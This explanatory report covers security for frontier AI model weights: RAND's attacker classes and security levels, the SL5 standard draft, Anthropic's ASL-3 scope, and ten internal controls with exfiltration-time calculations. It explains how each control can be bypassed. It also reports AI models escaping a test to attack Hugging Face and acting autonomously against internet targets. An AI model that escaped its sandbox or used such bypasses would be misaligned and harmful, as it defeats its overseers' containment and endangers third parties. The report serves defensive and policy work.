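# Access controls, security standards and audits for frontier AI models and their computing power

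## What has to be protected and who can reach it

Access control for frontier AI consists of the rules, technical barriers and checks that determine who may copy, run, test or use the most capable AI models, and who may buy or rent the chips those models need. Most of its methods come from ordinary computer security and trade secret protection. It took its present shape from 2023 on, when governments and AI companies began to treat the theft or misuse of a leading model as a public danger as well as a commercial loss.

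The work falls mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Definitions of the frontier differ. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, because they consider capability more directly related to risk than money or computing power. Several US state laws instead use computing power, with a threshold of more than 10^26 training operations.

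### Model weights

A trained language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. Later work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The report focused on weights because a single file holds the product of everything expensive about a model. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone rebuilding such weights from scratch would need that money, as well as the data and expertise.

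A thief who copies the file of weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

The stolen copy also runs without most of the developer's safeguards, because most of them are separate from the model. A developer that sells a model as a service keeps the weights on its own servers, where customers send their requests. The page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the layers of protection the company planned in October 2024: vetting of customers who want looser settings, automatic filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for closing loopholes. A copy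 of the weights includes none of these. It does keep the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further until that habit weakens. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the same weakness in models that anyone may download.

The developer also can't recall a stolen copy the way it can cancel a stolen password, because it has no control over a file on someone else's disk, and the holder can duplicate the file before anyone notices the loss. RAND cited two irreversible leaks, of a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, though it was sure about only one of them counting as the loss of a leading model. For the same reason, guarding particular copies becomes pointless once a developer has published a model's weights.

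### How big the file is

The size of the file follows from a multiplication. Developers commonly store each weight, or parameter, in 16 bits, which is two bytes. A model with one trillion parameters therefore takes up

10^12 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes = 2 terabytes.

The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on one portable drive. That size is realistic for late 2026, since the French company Mistral published a model that large in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

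Two bytes per weight is also often more than a model needs, because engineers routinely round weights to fewer bits. This is called quantisation, and it shrinks the file but loses some accuracy. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, but the download is only 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The engineering paper *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) uses even fewer bytes per weight, storing a DeepSeek model of about 763 billion parameters, optional parts included, in 337.6 gibibytes (0.36 terabytes).

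| Model | Parameters | File size | Bytes per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek model in *DeepInfer-Mac* | 763 billion | 0.36 TB | 0.47 |

RAND expected models to keep growing and thought their size would help defenders, because a large file is easier to catch on its way out. Models have grown, but compression has offset part of that advantage. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as the worked example, a trillion-parameter model of 2 terabytes, but its file is smaller. Sending 2 terabytes out of a building over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. At half a byte per parameter, the same model takes a little over one hour. A security team that bases its alarm thresholds on the uncompressed size will set them too high.

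The DeepSeek model in *DeepInfer-Mac* ran on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. Serving thousands of users at once still takes a data centre, but a thief with a single purpose may not need to serve other users.

### Ideas, data and chips

Most rules name model weights as the asset to protect, but developers have others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such ideas are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year.

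Ideas are also much harder to protect than weights, because they are in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Participants in the study's workshop thought that even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Training code is somewhat safer because a full training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, too many for anyone to memorize.

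An adversary that steals a model's weights has a working model the same day. Stealing an idea, such as a training method, gives it nothing to run, but it can apply the method to every model it builds afterwards if it has the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore let a company choose separate levels of protection for the two, such as strong protection for weights and more modest protection for ideas.

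Unlike a developer's other assets, customer data belongs to someone else. It consists of the questions, files and business records that people hand over when they use a model. Brundage and colleagues list its theft alongside the theft of models among the risks an inspector should examine. Protecting models can put customer data at greater risk, because a developer that watches its customers closely for misuse has to read or keep more of what they send, and then has more to lose in a break-in.

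The last asset is compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, or the amount of calculation they perform. Chips can't be copied like files, so control works through sales, exports and rental contracts. Controlling compute also limits the damage if other assets are stolen, because a stolen training recipe is of little use to an adversary without the chips to carry it out. It does more to prevent an adversary from training new models than from running a stolen one, as the laptop example shows.

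### The four groups

Most practical questions about access concern who already has it or could get it. There are four such groups, and they need different controls.

Employees who work with the weights and intruders who try to reach them should be considered together, because a capable intruder tries to gain an employee's permissions. An employee may also be working for an outsider, for money or under threat. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that in 2023 the head of the US National Security Agency, Paul Nakasone, and the ambassador for cyberspace, Nathaniel Fick, warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Stopping a foreign intelligence service requires different defenses from stopping an amateur, and RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, give developers and governments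 a common scale for specifying which they mean.

Contractors, outside testers and AI agents have access because the developer gave it to them to do a job. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own by running code and operating other software, so it can misuse access much as a person can, and faster. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) treats the attack as evidence of deep flaws in the developers' security and in their regulation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic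 scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). These cases show, more narrowly, that one supplier's way of building tests can introduce the same weakness into several of them.

Customers who use a model through a service have no access to its weights, but they can still use its output to do harm, for instance to plan a cyberattack. They can also collect its answers in bulk and train a rival model on them, a practice called distillation. The developer controls how the model is used through filters, monitoring and its choice of customers, all of which work only while customers have to go through the service. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) describes the alternative, in which anyone may download the model and run it on their own machines.

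People who buy or rent chips may have no dealings with a frontier developer, but the chips would let them train a powerful model of their own or run a stolen one. Governments write the rules for these sales and rentals, and chip sellers and cloud companies have to find out who each customer is, who owns it and how it plans to use the chips.

The groups overlap. A testing firm may work partly through the service that ordinary customers use and partly on the developer's own machines, and a cloud company that rents out chips may also store a developer's weights. In such cases, the controls should depend on what a person can reach, regardless of how the contract describes that person's role.

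### Policy, control, evaluation, audit

Much confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish between a rule, the mechanism that enforces it, a test of that mechanism and an inspection of the whole system. For example, a developer might set a rule that no employee acting alone should be able to copy the weights.

The security policy is the written rule that nobody copies weights without a second authorised person's approval, because otherwise one bribed or careless employee could lose the whole model. According to a definition under *security policy* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), policies generally cover "what" and "why" but not "how".

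NIST defines *access control* as the process of granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information, or to enter a facility. In the example, the storage system controls access by refusing the copy command until a colleague approves. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 were similar. An employee who wanted access to weights would give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device, get another employee's approval and then have access only for a limited time.

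Evaluation, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, covers any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Here the developer might give a team of testers one employee's login and two weeks to get the weights out. (In most writing on AI the word has a narrower sense, a test of what the model itself can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network.)

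In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence so that others can be confident that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For audits of frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must be independent and must see non-public information. The auditor in the example would start from the company's public claim that two people approve every copy. It would pull a year of logs, match each copy to an approval and ask staff about exceptions. It would also check that the testers had attacked the system the company actually uses.

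The public claim can be false even when the control works and the test was honest. For example, the testers may fail to get anything out of the main storage system, while the auditor finds a second copy of the weights on a research machine where nobody ever applied the rule.

### From promises to inspection

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covers unreleased model weights. The companies agreed to give access only to people whose jobs require it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to store and work with the weights in a suitably secure environment.

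The promise had large gaps. It applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so it didn't cover the weights of GPT-4. Each company promised to protect weights from insiders as it already protected its most valuable trade secrets, but nobody was assigned to check. The companies intended the promise to last until regulation covered the same issues. Eight more companies, including the chip designer Nvidia, joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

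In the same month, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Such documents, called safety frameworks, state which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, including security measures. If evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer must protect it more strongly.

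That was more specific than the White House text, but the developer still wrote the rules and could rewrite them. Anthropic's policy had gone through eight versions by May 2026. The May 2025 revision, which the company described as minor, removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards has to withstand. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The change was significant for anyone relying on the policy for protection against a rogue employee. The company also assessed its own compliance. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, and it concluded from its own records that the added risk was minimal.

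Laws in California and the European Union began to fill the gap in 2025 and 2026, and statutes in New York and Illinois are due to take effect at the start of 2027. Outside inspection developed more slowly. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products. Developers that gave assessors internal access could influence the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its results. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits and placed the best existing practice at the lowest level.

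Anthropic's policy is a small example of this shift. The February 2026 version introduced Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the danger from all its deployed models. Two months later, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose part of its board, the right to request external review of those reports and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

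## Choosing which attackers to defend against

A developer needs to decide which attackers it wants to stop before spending money on security, because measures that might keep out an intelligence service slow down everyone who works on the model. A 2024 RAND report described five classes of attacker and a security level to match each, and later standards and company policies use this scale.

RAND deliberately chose fixed levels, although general computer security frameworks had moved towards letting each organisation define its own needs. That approach is reasonable when the organisation bears the losses itself. But two security teams using it can reach very different conclusions about what good security requires, which matters more when a theft could also harm the public.

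### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and describes each by an operation's staff, duration, budget and starting advantages. The attackers named for each class are only examples of who might run such an operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in their 2026 study of algorithmic insights.

| Class | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget | Starting advantages |
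| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, legitimate access in place of money and skill |
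| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | The same institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

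The same country can appear in both of the last two rows. The most cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, which cost up to a hundred times as much. So "keep out a foreign state" is too vague a target, and the developer also has to judge how badly that state would want the model.

OC3 includes both disgruntled researchers and ransomware gangs, which have little in common. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a comparable investment, but the measures only partly overlap. A developer can therefore defend against only some of the attackers in this class, and the ones it neglects are usually the insiders, as Anthropic's case below shows.

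### 38 ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security and two specialists in insider threats. It used these interviews and a literature review to list 38 ways of gaining access to model weights, in nine categories. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

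The list of attack methods runs from unpatched software and stolen passwords, through bribery and planted job candidates, to armed break-ins and military takeover. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others rely on neglect. The breach at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the vendor had issued a fix.

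The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score estimates the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. It doesn't give the chance that somebody eventually succeeds, which is higher. If a single attempt has a 10 per cent chance, ten independent attempts have

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65,

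or about a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets through. A frontier developer attracts many attackers, so a low score for each of them is less comforting than it looks.

Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A security team that has faced only criminals may have no defense against those eight and may not know they exist.

The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. They largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about states, physical intrusion, supply chains and human spies. RAND thought its estimates were more likely to be too low than too high. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Published prices are also misleading, since a state that has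 already built a hacking tool pays very little to use it again.

### Five security levels

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND assigned each security measure to the lowest level at which attackers could carry out the attack it counters. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

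| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples from RAND's benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive assets; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops; tracking of every copy; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them; an insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
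| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Limits on output built into hardware; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers' operations. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

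SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A single employee can therefore steal the model from a company that meets every item on the SL2 list.

RAND's lists are most useful for showing where a company falls short of what experts would expect. RAND did not intend them as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Extra effort in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one way in.

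The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, in which case most of the money spent on SL4 and SL5 is wasted. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would mean the money spent on SL5 is wasted. The evidence that might settle the disagreement is largely secret, so the higher levels deserve less confidence than the lower ones.

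### Why ideas are harder to confine

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked the same questions about ideas (algorithmic insights). They consulted 20 experts in a May 2025 workshop and in later exchanges. They kept the five classes of attacker and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each of which adds measures to the corresponding security level for model weights. Six of the 44 attacks they list are specific to ideas, including drawing a researcher into talking, exploiting what former employees know, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

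Weights are easier to confine than ideas, which are useful to a company only if its researchers share them. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights. Researchers can work with a model through software that never gives them the file, and keeping the file off laptops removes whole categories of attack.

Training methods are also harder to protect than model weights because they take up so little data. If a developer slowed its network so much that copying out a 2-terabyte model would take a year, the connection would still carry about 63 kilobytes per second. A thousand-word description of a new training method takes up roughly 6 kilobytes, so it would get out in about a tenth of a second.

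Rivals can partly infer a model's design from its speed and answers. Once a product openly uses an approach, such as having the model reason before it answers, they also know that the approach works.

The main defense is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, each with a list of who may enter. At ISL4 cryptography separates the compartments, so that a foreign state's spy on the staff would reach only one area of research. At ISL5 nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and all work on those ideas takes place at approved sites. The ISL5 benchmark also includes travel restrictions and living quarters on site.

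These measures slow down a research company, because progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting ideas to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does. They suggest asking how long an idea will stay valuable. If competitors are likely to discover it within weeks, ISL4 is hard to justify.

The lower levels provide much more protection for their cost. The experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks exploit the defender's mistakes, and most of the remedies at ISL1 and ISL2 are cheap. The ratings are coarse, since each expert answered yes or no for each attack and the study converted the totals to a five-point scale.

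### The SL5 standard

RAND described SL5 in general terms and left others to work out how to build it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published a first attempt, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in March as version 0.1. The task force was founded a year earlier within the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The draft's acknowledgements include the head of security at OpenAI, the deputy head at Anthropic, a former head at Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Their help does not imply that they endorse the draft or commit their employers to SL5.

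The June 2026 update of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls in 10 families. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay repeats an existing control and adds whatever the new purpose requires, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what is new. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain commands, which each organisation chooses. The SL5 text directs that choice towards operations on protected models and on the keys that encrypt them. For operations on weights, it also requires at least one of the two people to hold the highest internal clearance.

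A company that met all 43 controls would still not reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues began with requirements that take years to prepare, and they note that SL5 also needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security standards.

#### How the design works

The design is meant to defend against an OC5 operation, mainly at a company close to fully automating AI research. The draft argues that a model is then more valuable for research inside the company than for serving customers. This assumption makes the design more practical, since a model that doesn't serve the public can run on a network with no outside connection.

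That isolated network contains weight enclaves, smaller zones that hold the protected models. Any system that needs direct access to the weights, whether to train the model, run it or study its internals, runs inside an enclave. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write and try out code interactively. Researchers, and AI models that do research, run their experiments in the wider isolated network, where the rules are looser.

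Each enclave occupies a single building. A physical limit on its outbound connection is meant to prevent anyone from sending out the weights, even if every other defense has failed. People have to carry larger transfers on encrypted storage devices.

That rule could seriously hamper developers who want to train one model across several data centres, because the sites must constantly exchange updates. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under the limit. One idea, which they call speculative, is to carry updates between sites once a day. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a state, because the answer determines how strict the rule has to be.

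#### What has to start early

One reason to start now is that a company can't easily add all the required physical security features to a finished data centre. The draft adapts the US intelligence community's building rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. The perimeter has to block sound and radio signals, windows are prohibited unless safety codes require them, and entrances have double doors that admit one person at a time.

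Chips also take years to develop. SL5 calls for AI chips that protect the model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the draft gives as an example, memory protection still depends on the computer's main processor. Commercial suppliers also don't design for attackers who can physically tamper with the hardware. A developer that wants stronger protection has to persuade chip makers to include it while they are still designing the next generation.

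The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity tiers, with closer vetting and monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to catch a state's agents, since it has no access to government clearance procedures. They leave open whether the government would have to take part.

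The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nobody has tested the six-month figure, and it makes sense only for a company that already has the buildings, chips and staff. The timing is tight even by the project's own account. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that automated AI research will likely arrive before SL5 on the default path.

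### What Anthropic defends against, and what it leaves out

Anthropic has published an unusually exact account of the attackers it does not claim to stop. Its stronger protections carry the name ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. In February 2026 they covered Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and several others. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 should make models highly protected against most attempts to steal their weights, including attempts by criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Three kinds of attacker are out of scope:

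- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new attack methods or by compromising an insider;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, which can develop new attacks from undiscovered software flaws;
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights.

The May 2025 revision changed a footnote to widen the exclusion of insiders to all sophisticated ones and all those under a state's control.

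The February 2026 report defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill, as any who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. The only insiders still in scope are those who have no such access and cannot request it.

ASL-3 and SL3 have similar names but cover different attackers. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to stop the criminal groups in OC3 but leaves out many of the insiders. Anthropic has measures that hinder insiders, such as two-party approval for access to weights, but it doesn't claim that they would stop a determined employee with access. It says that defending against the excluded attackers would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

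#### What version 3 changed

Before 2026, Anthropic had made a stronger promise, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

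RAND's SL4 appears only in the recommendations, which apply it to models that could help moderately resourced teams make new biological or chemical weapons, and to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. For the first group, the company itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. For the second, it plans ambitious security research projects and near-complete logging of its AI development, but doesn't name a level it will reach.

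Version 3 also dropped fixed lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic had found too rigid. Instead, a developer should make a strong argument that its models are safe from particular kinds of attacker. This lets a company adopt better methods as they appear, but it gives outsiders much less to check, because judging the strength of an argument is a matter of opinion, unlike confirming that a control exists. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the argument is strong enough.

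Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will match them or delay. Neither commitment applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and their security is uncertain. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

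Anthropic's recommendation for automated research and the SL5 draft address almost the same situation but differ by one security level. Anthropic wants developers to show that even users backed by top-tier states couldn't cause a catastrophe with a stolen model, and it considers SL4 roughly sufficient. SL4 is designed to stop operations costing up to $10 million. The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes that a state would make stealing such a model a top priority and spend up to $1 billion. Anthropic's lower level is easier to defend if the most capable states have joined an enforceable safety agreement, because its policy would then no longer count them as threats to one another's model weights. Without such an agreement, the SL5 draft's assumption seems more realistic.

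### Is a higher level worth its cost?

Few people dispute that high security is a heavy burden on a research company. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. In the later study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that people who stressed either the need for security or its burden generally did not deny the other. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption for a particular company.

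Competition makes the cost harder to accept. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company would then fall behind and lose influence, and the world might be no safer. A similar argument applies to theft, because if two companies have equally capable models and only one has reached SL4, a state can steal the other's model.

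The argument is a better reason not to pause than to accept a low security level. A developer that protects its weights is also protecting its most valuable commercial property, so it keeps much of the benefit even if no other developer does the same. The robbery argument also fails for the company with the best model, because a thief who wants that model can't steal it from another company. Part of the work, such as designing facilities or negotiating with chip makers, can go on alongside research.

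The case for a higher level rests largely on the companies' own descriptions of the danger. Anthropic's policy covers models that could help create weapons capable of catastrophic damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and it treats theft of the weights as one route to that outcome. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point and rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". A company that believes its model could contribute to such a disaster would find it hard to argue that it isn't responsible for protecting the model from states.

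A reasonable security target depends on who would misuse the model. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic is mainly concerned about individuals and small groups with limited resources. They couldn't mount an OC4 operation, so security that stops criminals but not states is a fairly good fit, unless a state steals the model and then leaks or sells it. For automated AI research, a state is the most likely to misuse the model, so a target that excludes states fails to address the main danger.

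One company may be unable to close that gap alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company always expected that some later safeguards, such as making its models highly robust against misuse by states, would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped governments would be helping by then. RAND and the SL5 draft also say that SL5 may require government involvement. RAND gave no such warning about SL4, so the difficulty of SL5 doesn't excuse a company from attempting SL4.

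Meanwhile, attackers are improving, partly because of the models themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, traces the largest set of changes in the company's report that month, including changes to its appendix on weight security, to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had tested Claude Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and had deliberately given it internet access. In late July, it ran one challenge 122 times on several models. In ten of those runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet, for a total of 19 distinct actions. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its report.

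A model with such skills might attack its own developer from inside. The SL5 draft treats a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to it for later versions. The same skills also help outside attackers. RAND's attacker classes specify how many people work for how many months, which assumes that people do the work. If AI agents can replace most of the ten professionals in an OC3 operation, a group with an OC2 attacker's budget may be able to mount one, and a developer that chose SL2 in 2024 would have to reconsider its security level.

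## Restricting access to model weights inside a company

In an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten controls for protecting the weights of its ASL-3 models. Because they are designed for ASL-3, they don't aim to stop states, or insiders who already have access to the weights. The company listed the same ten in August but redacted caveats on six without identifying which six, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Outsiders therefore know much less about how well each control works than about what it should do.

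These ten controls are only a selection. Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included planting fake model weights as bait for intruders and regularly sweeping its premises for surveillance devices. The company lists physical attacks as one of the six main routes to its weights, but none of the ten deals with someone entering a data centre and removing a disk.

### The ten controls, stage by stage

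An outside thief usually has to pass for an employee, reach the weights and then get a copy out. Nine of the controls each interrupt one of these stages, and central monitoring covers all three.

| Stage of the theft | Control | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing for an employee | Hardware keys | Staff log in with a physical token that works only on the genuine site |
| Passing for an employee | Approved software only | Employee devices refuse to run any program the company has not approved |
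| Passing for an employee | Authorised devices | Only company-managed machines can log in to systems that contain weights |
| Reaching the weights | Network segmentation | Barriers separate more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones |
| Reaching the weights | Network source rules | Systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials |
| Reaching the weights | Hourly re-authentication | Cloud accounts with special privileges have to log in again every hour |
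| Reaching the weights | Two-party approval | A second employee has to approve each request for access |
| Getting the copy out | Storage restrictions | Cloud systems refuse to write weights to storage outside the security perimeter |
| Getting the copy out | Outbound traffic limit | The network caps the speed at which data can leave |
| Any stage | Central monitoring | One system collects the logs and flags unusual patterns |

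A thief who sets up a fake login page can collect an employee's password and one-time code and type both into the real page. A hardware key defeats this attack because it responds only to the genuine web address. But the key protects only the login. Afterwards, the employee's computer holds a token, a piece of data that proves to other systems that the user has logged in. Malicious software can copy that token.

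Allowing only approved software blocks most malicious programs. But engineers need tools that run code from ordinary files, such as the Python interpreter, and approving the interpreter allows any code it is given to run. Restricting logins to company devices blocks attacks through an employee's home computer, the route attackers used against LastPass. It doesn't help once an attacker controls a company laptop, because the attacker's requests then come from an authorised device.

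Rules that accept access tokens only from approved networks make a stolen token useless on the thief's own machines. The thief can get around them by sending commands through a computer inside an approved network. Hourly re-authentication limits how long stolen credentials work, but a thief can copy a 2-terabyte model within an hour on any connection faster than about 4.4 gigabits per second. Malicious software on an employee's computer can also wait for that person to log in again.

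Segmentation prevents an intruder in the email system, for example, from moving freely to a training cluster. Some systems have to work between segments, such as the ones that install a new model on the servers that run it, and a capable attacker will look for those first.

Two-party approval is the most useful of the ten against insiders, because most of the others check whether a request comes from a genuine employee. It depends on the approver paying attention. Anthropic describes the same weakness in how its employees review commands proposed by its coding agent. Their review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop being careful. People approving access to weights may become careless too if nearly every request is legitimate. A company can test this by sending its approvers improper requests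 and counting how many they approve.

Requiring a colleague's approval also doesn't suit automated accounts. A server that has to load the model overnight can't wait for someone to approve it, so its account needs permanent permission, and a thief who takes over that account may not need anyone's approval.

Copying model weights from one cloud account to another can be the fastest way to steal them, since the data may never pass through the developer's own outbound connection. Storage restrictions block copies to destinations outside the perimeter. The outbound traffic limit is meant to slow a thief who instead splits the file and sends the pieces over an ordinary network connection.

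Central monitoring looks for departures from normal behaviour, so it is better at catching an outsider than a researcher who works with the weights every day. It also has to raise the alarm before the thief gets the weights out, so it depends heavily on the traffic limit to slow the transfer.

### How much time a traffic limit buys

The time a thief needs depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

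time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ bandwidth in bits per second.

A trillion-parameter model of 2 terabytes contains 8 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits, where the 8 converts bytes to bits. At 100 megabits (10^8 bits) per second, copying it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The speeds in the table are illustrative because Anthropic's appendix gives no figure for the company's limit.

| Outbound limit | Full file (2 TB) | Same model at half a byte per parameter (0.5 TB) |
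| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

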